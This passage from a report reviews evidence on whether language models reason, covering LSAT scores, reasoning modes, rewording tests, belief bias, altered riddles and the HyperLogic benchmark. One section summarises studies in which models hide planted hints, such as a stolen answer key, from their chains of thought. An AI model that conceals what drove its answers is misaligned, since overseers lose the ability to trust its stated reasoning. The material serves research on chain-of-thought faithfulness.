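Five years earlier, the system in *From LSAT* (2021), which combined explicit logical inference with a language model, got 56.8% of items right. That is a score of 151 on the LSAT's scale of 120 to 180, close to the median for human candidates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 149, better than about 40% of test-takers, and GPT-4 scored 163, better than about 88%.

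Those scores come from a slightly different exam that still included "logic games", puzzles much like the house grids in ZebraLogic. Hill (2023), in *LSAT scraps 'logic games' section, adds more logical reasoning*, reported that a second scored section of logical reasoning would replace the games in August 2024.

Old exams are also easy to find, so a model may have seen the items in training. OpenAI checked for this by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each item, and found matches for 39% of the LSAT items. Without those items, GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169. If memorization had inflated the score, removing them should have lowered it, but the remaining items may have been easier. The search could also miss a copy with slightly different wording.

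### A new test and ten old ones

Ku avoided this problem by using the LSAT from April 2025, the latest published by the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT and publishes one used test a year. The training data of all eight models ended before then, in one case only a month before. Ku also used 1,037 items from ten older practice tests, which the models might have seen. Each model got one item at a time, with the question "What is the answer?"

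| Model | New test: logical reasoning (%) | New test: reading comprehension (%) | New test: all 77 items (%) | Older tests: 1,037 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 98.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.0 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
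| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54.0 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46.0 | 66.7 | 53.2 | 63.2 |

The last two are distilled models, which are only about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1 and were trained to imitate its chains of thought. One mistake on this test still earned 180, the top score, so GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 would also have received it. The median score for students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

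A model that had memorized the older items should do better on them than on the new test. The results showed no consistent sign of this. Three of the six larger models did better on the older items and three did worse, and the biggest difference was 2.8 points in favour of the new test. The 8B distilled model did 10 points better on the older items. Ku attributes this to noise, because the same model's score on the new test ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt.

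The comparison couldn't have detected a small amount of memorization. A model with a true accuracy of 98% could easily score anywhere from 95% to 100% on 77 items, and memorization could add only two points to its score. The result on the new test alone is better evidence than the comparison, because a model can't recall items that came out after its training. It directly supports the claim that these models do well on new problems of the same kind. But they have probably trained on many earlier LSAT items, so they may have had a lot of practice with the format and question types, as human candidates do.

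### Changing the prompt and the order

Two other prompts made little difference. One told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a five-step method, and the other asked for only the letter of the answer. Across the three prompts, the six larger models' scores on the older items changed by less than a point. The five-step method may have slightly lowered scores on logical reasoning, where Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 97.8% to 95.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.1% to 97.5%. All the models could reason before replying, even when the prompt allowed only a letter.

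Shuffling the options changed the six larger models' scores on the older items by at most 0.3 points, so position bias can't explain those scores.

### How much does a perfect score add?

If a model gets each item right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then:

chance of a perfect score = *p*<sup>77</sup>

Kimi K2 Thinking got 97.2% of the older items right. At that accuracy, it would get a perfect score on a new 77-item test of similar difficulty about 11% of the time (0.972<sup>77</sup> ≈ 0.11). GPT-5, which got 98.8% of the older items right, would do so about 39% of the time. On the actual new test, Kimi K2 Thinking got a perfect score but GPT-5 missed an item.

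Based on the models' scores on the older items, there was about a three in four chance that at least one of the six larger models would get a perfect score on the new test with the first prompt. Those models took the new test 18 times across the three prompts, and by the same calculation, they should have gotten about three perfect scores. They got three, one from Kimi K2 Thinking and two from DeepSeek-R1. With the other two prompts, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 98.7% and 96.1%.

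A model with a true accuracy of 96.2% would still get all 77 items right about one time in 20, so the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of nearly 4%. The older items give a more precise estimate of the error rate. The difference between 76 and 77 correct answers is not evidence about whether a model reasons.

Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly answered all 74 English reading and math questions on South Korea's latest college entrance exam. This was a reporter's informal test, but it suggests that near-perfect results on new exams aren't limited to the LSAT.

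### What happens without extended reasoning?

Of the models in Ku's study, only GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 let users switch off the reasoning before the reply. The table shows their accuracy with reasoning on and off.

| Items | GPT-5, on (%) | GPT-5, off (%) | Claude Opus 4, on (%) | Claude Opus 4, off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tests, logical reasoning | 99.1 | 95.3 | 97.9 | 94.0 |
| Older tests, reading comprehension | 98.5 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
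| Older tests, all items | 98.8 | 95.5 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| New test, all items | 98.7 | 93.5 | 98.7 | 90.9 |

On the older items, reasoning cut GPT-5's errors from 47 to 12 and Claude Opus 4's from 48 to 22. With reasoning, GPT-5 missed only three items that it had answered correctly without it, and Claude Opus 4 missed only seven. Almost all of Claude Opus 4's improvement was in logical reasoning, where working through an inference should help most. Ku concludes that the reasoning contributes substantively to the models' performance.

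The same figures also support a more sceptical reading. Both models got over 95% of the older items right without extended reasoning, which added only about three points to their scores. They didn't necessarily use shortcuts on the items they answered without it, because a model can do a lot of computation before it writes anything. But a high score alone is weak evidence that the model needed a chain of thought.

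Switching off this mode may not have removed all written reasoning. In the sample responses Ku published, which come from runs with reasoning on, Claude Opus 4's reply went through all five options again before naming its answer. If it also did this with reasoning off, it still had a chain of thought, and the full benefit of writing steps would be larger than the table shows. A cleaner test would combine the letter-only prompt with reasoning switched off.

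The experiment also can't show what kind of reasoning helped. A model might use the extra steps to find the gap in an argument, or to compare the options until one looks best. The second possibility matters because Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models often gained the most from seeing the options.

### Right and wrong chains of thought

The distilled models also wrote long chains of thought, but got only about half of the new items right. One item shows how they differed from the larger models. In it, some scholars believe that the Massachusetts colony was the first government other than China's to issue paper currency, in 1690. A researcher says they are wrong because New France paid its soldiers with playing cards in 1685. The item asks which assumption would make the researcher's conclusion follow, and the correct answer is that the cards were made of paper.

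All six larger models chose the correct answer. The 7B distilled model rejected it, partly because it treated "the late 1600s" as later than 1685, and chose an option about whether people in Massachusetts had playing cards. The 8B model's output was five times as long as DeepSeek-R1's. It alternated between two wrong answers and ended with one of them, which it marked as uncertain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B also answered correctly despite misreading the question. It asks for an assumption that would be enough to establish the conclusion, but they looked for one that the argument needs, which is what the bus question asks for. The same option meets both descriptions here, so they still chose correctly, but the mistake could lead to a wrong answer on other items. For example, the bus argument needs option D, but D isn't enough to prove that the buses are more punctual.

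Ku also scored chains of thought against LSAC's official explanations for 209 items from two other old tests. Each option was worth two points, one for judging it correctly and one for giving the same underlying reason as the explanation, for a maximum of 10 points per item. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.89 when the final answer was right and 0.47 when it was wrong.

Much of that gap comes from the scoring method. A chain of thought that ends on a distractor normally gets both that option and the key wrong, so it loses all four points for them and can't score above 0.6. One that accepts the key and rejects the other options scores at least 0.5, even if all its reasons are wrong. The 0.89 figure is more informative because, if the chains of thought with correct answers got every option right, they also gave the official reason for about four options out of five. This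 suggests that correct answers usually came with good arguments, but Ku's pilot covered only the 7B distilled model, not the models with near-perfect scores.

Ku then trained the 7B model to predict these scores and used it to pick the best of five responses to each new item. This raised accuracy from 51.9% for the first response to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for a majority vote. All of the gain over the majority vote was in logical reasoning. The method got nine items right that the vote got wrong, so, given the overall accuracies, it must have got three wrong that the vote got right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in seven. Ku also instructed the scoring model to name the best answer, so it may have been judging the answers as well as the reasoning.

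### Does a chain of thought show how the model chose?

Researchers plant hints to check whether a model's chain of thought leaves out what decided its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint favouring a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought says so.

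In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Across more than 10,000 changed answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

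DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judging was more lenient, and that the model may have changed since the earlier study. A second automatic method put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but both studies found many cases in which the chain of thought left out something that had changed the answer.

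Models also acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. By a simple keyword count, they mentioned hints roughly 88% of the time in the chain of thought and 29% of the time in the final reply. This limits what anyone can learn from the responses of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ku's study, because their developers release only summaries of the chain of thought.

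Most of these hints pointed to wrong answers, whereas a useful shortcut in an exam points to the right one. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that gave DeepSeek-R1 both kinds of hint on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If exam cues work the same way, a model that chose option D in the bus question because of its cautious wording would rarely acknowledge it. However, when Balepur and colleagues tested models without showing them the question, the models sometimes did write down shallow cues.

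A model's written steps can affect its answer even if they don't mention a hint it used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain of thought can still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to write down different considerations, which then determine its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for such effects by restarting a model from different points in its chain of thought to find which sentences changed the answer.

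### Has the model already decided?

Another approach is to look inside the model while it reasons. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They compared the probes with a second language model that read the chain of thought so far and tried to tell which answer the first model had settled on. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

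On MMLU, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start, well before the answer was clear from the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the probes and the reader both started near chance and improved gradually, at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping the models once a probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy.

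The same pattern could explain why extended reasoning made so little difference to most LSAT items. When a model can solve an item without it, the chain of thought may mostly justify an answer the model has already reached. The model would use the steps to work out the answer on the few dozen items that it gets right only with reasoning. But this is a guess, because Boppana and colleagues didn't test logic exams, and they think MMLU was different mainly because its questions require recall.

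Early decisions may also be less common in small models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried a similar experiment on MMLU questions with the 7B distilled model from Ku's study and couldn't reproduce the early predictions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it didn't end up choosing, a probe could identify that option 79% of the time, but the final answer only 30% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that early predictions were more accurate for larger models.

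In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different choice: whether a model would use an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to push it toward the opposite choice. This changed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often wrote a justification for its new choice.

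### What could still explain the scores?

Cues in the wording of the options survive shuffling, and Ku didn't run an options-only test.

Simple cues in the answer options are unlikely to explain most of the score. They would have to reveal the correct answer to almost every question, and RoBERTa got only 43% on ReClor even when trained to answer from the options alone. The distilled models were given the same options as the larger models but scored about 55%. Larger models may pick up subtler cues, so the best test would be to give them only the options from the April 2025 exam.

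It is also unclear what a score of 180 means for a model. LSAC (2022) says that the LSAT measures skills critical to success in law school and predicts first-year performance better than any other single factor, but the evidence for this comes from people. Ku relies on that evidence to describe a perfect score as a well-validated sign of elite human analytic ability, and concludes that people are no longer alone in reaching the upper limit of that ability. This conclusion assumes that the score measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

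There is some reason to doubt that perfect LSAT scores show reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 did better than about 88% of people on the LSAT but only 8% to 22% on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take. A person who did so well against law school applicants would probably not do so badly against high school students. The literature exam includes essays and GPT-4 is an old model, but a model's LSAT score may not predict its other abilities as a person's would. The models in Ku's study also answered each question separately, without the time pressure that people face.

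Researchers could check whether an LSAT score means the same thing for models as for people by testing whether models with higher scores also do better on first-year law exams. Comparing the strongest models would reveal little, because their LSAT scores are nearly identical.

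## Do correct answers survive a change of wording or content?

A perfect LSAT score shows that a model can answer each question as the test writers worded it. A model that reasons should also answer correctly if we change a question about buses to be about trains, or change its facts so that passengers now complain half as often.

Researchers test this by changing a problem's wording or content while keeping the inference the same. A model shows invariance on a problem if it gives the same answer to every version, and robust correctness if all those answers are right. Invariance is easier to achieve because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version.

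### Being right on every version

Most studies compare a model's average accuracy before and after a change. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter condition. A model is competent at a kind of problem only if it solves every instance, of any size, in every equivalent wording. If *C*<sub>k</sub> is 1 when the model is right on version *k* and 0 when it is wrong, then each instance must satisfy:

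*C*<sub>0</sub> = *C*<sub>1</sub> = … = *C*<sub>K</sub> = 1

One failure shows that a model doesn't meet the condition, but no finite number of successes can prove that it does.

With two versions of each problem, a model can be right on both (*R*), wrong on both (*D*) or right on exactly one (*U*). For yes/no questions, these shares give:

*R* + *D* + *U* = 1

mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

invariance = *R* + *D*

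GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of one set of problems right in their original wording and 72.0% in an equivalent wording, but these similar scores hide many changes on individual problems. It was right on both versions of 54.6% of the problems, wrong on both versions of 12.6%, and right on only one version of 32.9%. Rewording turned 278 right answers into wrong ones and 314 wrong answers into right ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

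Given only the two accuracies, *R* could have been anywhere from 42% to 70%. The range is much narrower when both accuracies are high, because *R* can't be lower than their sum minus 100%. A model that got 98% on the LSAT and 98% on a reworded LSAT would have to answer both versions correctly for at least 96% of the items. Ku didn't reword the items, so the model's accuracy on a reworded LSAT is unknown.

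The condition is so strict that even a careful person would eventually fail it. Jiang and Zhai take the word "competence" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished knowing a language from using it. By that distinction, someone who knows a rule can still slip when applying it. So failing the condition shows that a model is unreliable, but not that it lacks the rule.

### Who is in front?

Jiang and Zhai applied the condition to a simple task about people standing in a line. A small example has three premises:

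- Ben is in front of Cara.
- Amy is in front of Ben.
- Cara is in front of Dan.

The question is whether Amy is in front of Dan. The equivalent version rewords some premises by swapping the names and using the opposite phrase, such as "Cara is behind Ben", and reorders both the premises and the list of names. The lines ranged from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each of nine lengths. The six models in the table had to answer with only yes or no, without a chain of thought.

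| Model | Original wording (%) | New wording (%) | Right on both (%) | Same answer to both (%) | Same answer when asked the original twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
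| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

The last column matters because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. GPT-5-mini gave conflicting answers on a quarter of the problems when the prompt was repeated unchanged, and on a third when it was reworded, so most of its inconsistency may have little to do with wording. Wording probably mattered more for GPT-4.1, which gave conflicting answers on only 3.6% of repeated prompts but 12.1% of reworded ones.

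Changing only the order of the premises made little difference to GPT-4.1's accuracy, which was 93.2%, but its accuracy was 84.1% when every premise used the opposite phrase.

Longer lines were harder. With 1,024 people in line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% right in the original wording and 68.5% in the new wording, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

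The task mainly tests reliability. The question doesn't require a long chain of inference, so these failures aren't evidence that the model can't follow one. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one premise. Anyone who finds "Amy is in front of Ben" and notices that no other premise mentions Amy can conclude that she is first. With 1,024 people, the solver has to find one relevant sentence among 1,023 and read it correctly.

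A second task lacked this simple way out. Models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from rules about invented words. The rules read "If a and b, then c" in one version and "c holds whenever a and b hold" in the other. GPT-4.1 was right on both versions in 90.0% of pairs with 4 rules, but in only 39.5% with 16. Across eight models, average accuracy differed by less than two points between the wordings, yet the models were right on exactly one version in 18% to 32% of pairs.

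### Does reasoning make answers reliable?

When models could reason before answering, nearly all of these failures disappeared on lines of up to 1,024 people. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions of 79.2% of the problems without reasoning and 99.4% at high reasoning effort, where its accuracies on the two versions were 99.9% and 99.4%. Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer in 99.9% of the pairs where it finished reasoning on both versions, but it often ran out of its 24,000-token budget. Counting unfinished answers as disagreements lowered that figure to 75.4%.

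On problems with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort still solved 94.0% of the original versions, but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. It averaged more than 15,000 tokens per problem and didn't reach its token limit.

Length may not be the cause, because Jiang and Zhai also changed which premises they reworded. In the shorter problems they gave GPT-5.4, the reworded premises always described the back of the line, but at 2,048 they were scattered at random. When Jiang and Zhai scattered the reworded premises in shorter problems for other models, accuracy usually fell, by up to 7.7 points.

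Errors in the reworded problems could also contribute to the drop. In a sample prompt that Jiang and Zhai published, one premise reads "Mark is behind Donna" when the intended order has Donna behind Mark, so the question has no definite answer. Such errors can't be common in the problems with up to 1,024 people, since GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of them. But the larger problems came from a different procedure, so someone should check them before treating the drop as evidence of a limit on reasoning.

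Invariance is a poor measure by itself. On the same problems, a program that always answered "no" would have perfect invariance and be right half the time. GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to more of the pairs with 2,048 people at low effort (82.5%) than at high effort (67.0%). But the formulas above imply that it got both versions right less often at low effort (about 50% of pairs) than at high effort (about 63%).

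Jiang and Zhai didn't test people on the task. A person with a pencil could presumably solve the short problems in either wording, but might well miss the relevant one among 2,047 sentences.

### Patterns tied to particular words

Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version from 93.1% to 70.9%. The model answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2% with the new words. A ranking of these models on one set of words could therefore be wrong for another, even though the logic is identical.

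Unfamiliar words weren't always a problem. Qwen3.5-27B got 87.1% right when the relation was "more zorbic than", an invented comparison. With an invented direction, "vorpward of", it got 54.6% of the reworded versions right, even though the prompt explained how to reverse the relation. The model may have inferred how "zorbic" worked from the familiar phrase "more … than".

Training can produce a skill that is just as narrow. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on correct answers to problems using six other relations, such as seniority and arrival time. It reached 100% on those relations, but its accuracy with "in front of" was 56.4%, compared with 55.6% before training. Reinforcement learning on a wider set of relations, again without "in front of", raised accuracy on "in front of" to 81.2% in one run and 78.1% in another. A model can therefore score perfectly on familiar wording and barely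 improve on new wording, though some training does carry over. The two methods used different data, so these results don't show which is better in general.

An early version of the task also contained an accidental shortcut, because it listed the names in the same order as the line. After training on these problems, Qwen3.5-9B got at least 99% right at every length, but it got 62.3% when Jiang and Zhai shuffled the list. Qwen3.5-27B used the shortcut without special training, scoring 90.5% with the ordered list and 77.3% with the shuffled one.

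### Linda and Bob

An influential earlier study used famous errors in human judgment. In the Linda problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people tend to choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

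In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) suspected that models had learned to recognise such problems by their wording. They defined token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when the words change but the logic doesn't. To detect it, they compared how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. If a model reasons, the two counts should be about equal.

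In one experiment, models tried each of 500 problems after a similar solved example about Linda and again after one about a man called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 253 and 18. GPT-4o showed no such bias when it answered directly (14 and 18), but did when it reasoned step by step (64 and 22).

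The name may not have caused the difference. The published Bob example also has a different story, about an environmentalist, and its correct option comes second, while the Linda example's comes first. According to the researchers' description of how they wrote the test problems, the correct option also came first in most of them. Unless they shuffled the options afterwards, a model that copied the answer's position from the example would have done better after the Linda example. Copying the position would still be a shortcut, but a different one from recognising the name.

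Another experiment replaced a tempting detail with an irrelevant one in 400 problems. Without solved examples, GPT-4o got only the irrelevant version right for 360 problems and only the tempting version right for 5. After three solved examples, it got almost everything right, and the counts fell to 1 and 0. When it also reasoned step by step, the bias partly returned, with counts of 72 and 3. People are prone to the same mistake, so this failure doesn't distinguish models from people.

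Comparing losses with gains can also miss serious unreliability. GPT-5-mini had 278 losses and 314 gains on the line problems, which isn't a significant difference, so it would pass this test even though it got only one version right in a third of the pairs. Jiang and colleagues tested models that predate the first reasoning models, so their results can't show whether the bias persists in current ones.

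### Strange and implausible content

Changing a problem's subject can separate logic from background knowledge. DivLogicEval, a benchmark by Chung and colleagues, joins unrelated sentences with formal logic. In one item, if a crowd is waiting at a bus terminal or Beck's first contribution will appear on Monday evening, then James and Ella killed someone. GPT-4 answered incorrectly because it treated the waiting crowd as a fact instead of a condition.

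The strange content explains only part of the difficulty. GPT-4 scored 32.2% on the benchmark in words and 39.1% when the problems used logical symbols. Guessing would get 25%, so GPT-4 did poorly on the logic in either form, at least when it had to answer without a chain of thought.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 51.3% on a subset of 40 items, while every other model scored below 36% on the full test without solved examples. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 80.5%. Four graduate students averaged 86.7% on 60 items, but the researchers chose them because they had done well on the symbolic version. So at least one model, like people, can now answer most items correctly despite their strange content.

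Telling GPT-3.5 not to use logical reasoning, as described earlier, slightly raised its accuracy on ReClor and LogiQA 2.0 but lowered it by 3.6 points on DivLogicEval. This drop is weak evidence that DivLogicEval depends more on logic, because the same paper elsewhere reports a score of 29.6% under the ordinary prompt instead of 32.2%, which would reduce the drop to one point. Scores also varied by 2.4 points across five identical runs of a Gemini model.

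The rise on LogiQA 2.0 looks more convincing on a stricter measure, which gives credit only if the model answers correctly in all four rotations of the options. On this measure, GPT-3.5's score rose from 15.9% to 20.7%, too large an increase to attribute to chance. But the instruction may have only made the model's choices less dependent on the order of the options. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that GPT-3.5's scores on exam questions didn't depend on being free to reason explicitly. Chung and colleagues didn't try the instruction on any newer model, so the experiment doesn't show how those models reach their much higher scores.

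Plausible content can also mislead. For example, the argument "all things with an engine need oil, cars need oil, therefore cars have engines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. Accepting such arguments, or rejecting valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, is called belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites decades of evidence for it in people and several studies that found it in language models.

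Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) measured how plausibility biased 14 models' judgments of 160 short arguments (*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*). On average, accuracy was 10.8 points higher when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was as large as 46.9 points for the weaker models but below 2 points for the best ones.

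Those gaps may reflect more than belief. Half of the arguments used nonsense words, as in "all blargs are zimons", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Logic and "plausibility" therefore agree on these arguments whenever they are invalid, so a model that tended to answer "invalid" would show a gap even if it had no beliefs about blargs. The small gaps of the best models are easier to interpret because they suggest that neither bias is strong.

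Some competitions now penalise belief bias directly. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, one contest scores systems by:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much believability affects the answers. A content effect of 0 leaves accuracy unchanged, while one of 1 cuts the score by about 41%.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

The altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues test something different, because the small change in wording also changes the right answer. On average, the models did much worse on the altered riddles while people did better, but results varied widely between models.

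| Solver | Riddles reproduced almost word for word (%) | Original riddles right (%) | Altered riddles right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| 100 people | – | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro usually accounted for changes to the riddles and did slightly better than people. Memorizing a riddle can therefore lead a model to answer without accounting for a change, but it doesn't always.

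About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating a plain question as a trick. One altered riddle was "What do you call a fly with wings?", and the answer is "a fly". Someone who asks that probably wants a clever reply, so expecting a trick isn't unreasonable. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles in one session, while the models were given each riddle separately. Seeing both kinds gave people a hint, which may explain some of the difference between them and the models, though they still had to notice which questions were plain.

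None of the models used extended reasoning, but other studies suggest that it doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, which is normally about how fast a population grows, in which the only pair of rabbits is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

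In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered ones. Prompting the models to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models came out between October 2024 and May 2025, and some of the open models were older, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

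Examples of this failure are easy to collect, which makes it hard to say how common it is. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed famous puzzles to make them trivial, and tried another change whenever large models solved the result. These puzzles prove that the mistake happens, but because they were selected for being answered wrongly, a model's score on them can't show how often it would fail on other altered puzzles.

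## How do models do on logic problems that offer no options?

If a problem has no answer options, a model can't compare or eliminate them, or notice that its own answer isn't listed. If high scores came mainly from using the options, models should do badly on new problems that require them to produce the answer. Good results on such problems would show that a model can do well on logic without that help, though not how it answers LSAT items.

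ZebraLogic also offers no options, but all its puzzles are grids of one type, so a model could have learned a routine for them. HyperLogic, a Chinese-language benchmark, is a better test because its problems vary much more.

### Building HyperLogic

*HyperLogic* began with 228 short problems written by undergraduates who had studied logic. The topics included travel plans, course selection, security alerts, and truth-tellers and liars. AI agents then made these problems harder. One agent planned the changes, two others rewrote the background and the questions, and a fourth rejected drafts that were too easy or had missing rules. The changes included adding misleading details, calling the same person by different names, and asking what would follow if one fact were different.

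This produced 195 Base items, each with a background of about 3,300 Chinese characters and an average of 4.7 sub-questions. The agents made some of these even harder to create 100 Hard items, each with one question and a background of about 8,700 characters.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 separately translated each finished problem into a list of unknowns, their possible values and the rules that restrict them. Solver programs then calculated the answers, so a problem could have an answer key even if it was too hard for the model that wrote it.

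The three-house puzzle from earlier shows what the solvers do. Without its last clue, that the milk drinker is not in the second house, three arrangements fit the other five clues:

| Arrangement | First house | Second house | Third house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter, gardener | Arnold, cook | Eric, photographer |
| 2 | Peter, cook | Eric, photographer | Arnold, gardener |
| 3 | Peter, cook | Eric, gardener | Arnold, photographer |

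A HyperLogic-style question might ask how many arrangements are possible (three), whether Peter must live in the first house (yes), or who could be the photographer (Eric or Arnold). Someone who stopped after finding one arrangement would get the count wrong and name only one possible photographer.

A solver's answer can be wrong if the translation is wrong, so a human logic expert reviewed both translations with help from an AI agent. To find missing rules, a checker looked for arrangements that a translation allowed but the text ruled out, such as one with Arnold in the first house. To find invented rules, it removed each rule in turn and checked whether the text permitted the newly possible arrangements. The researchers released an item only if both corrected translations gave the same answers.

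### Results on the seeds and Base items

Seven models each answered every seed and Base item three times, without tools and at their highest available reasoning setting. A Base item counted as correct only if the model answered all its sub-questions correctly. The last column shows what each model's score on whole items would be if its errors on the sub-questions were independent.

| Model | Seeds (%) | Base, sub-questions (%) | Base, whole items (%) | Whole items if errors were independent (%) |
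|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 38 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 52.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 81.2 | 51.8 | 37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 15 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8 | 73.2 | 44.6 | 23 |

As on LogiHard, all-or-nothing scoring makes the error rate on whole items higher than the error rate on sub-questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.6% of the sub-questions right but only 77.6% of the items. In an average run, it got about 68 of the 922 sub-questions wrong, spread over about 44 items, so a 7% error rate on sub-questions became a 22% error rate on items. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten only about 70% of the items right (0.926<sup>4.7</sup> ≈ 0.70). It scored higher because its errors tended to fall in the same items.

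The scoring also explains why the two best models appear to do worse on Base than on the seeds. Both did slightly better on Base when scored by sub-question. This comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it doesn't suggest that the rewriting made individual questions harder for these two models. The other five models did worse on Base by either measure.

In 99 of its 585 attempts at Base items, GLM-5.3 reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a usable answer. It was fully right in about 55% of the attempts it finished, compared with 45.6% of all attempts.

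Guessing can't explain much of these scores. Some sub-questions have yes/no answers, but a model that guessed on five of those would get them all right only about 3% of the time. Others require a complete list or an exact count. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are therefore good evidence that it can solve new logic problems without being given options.

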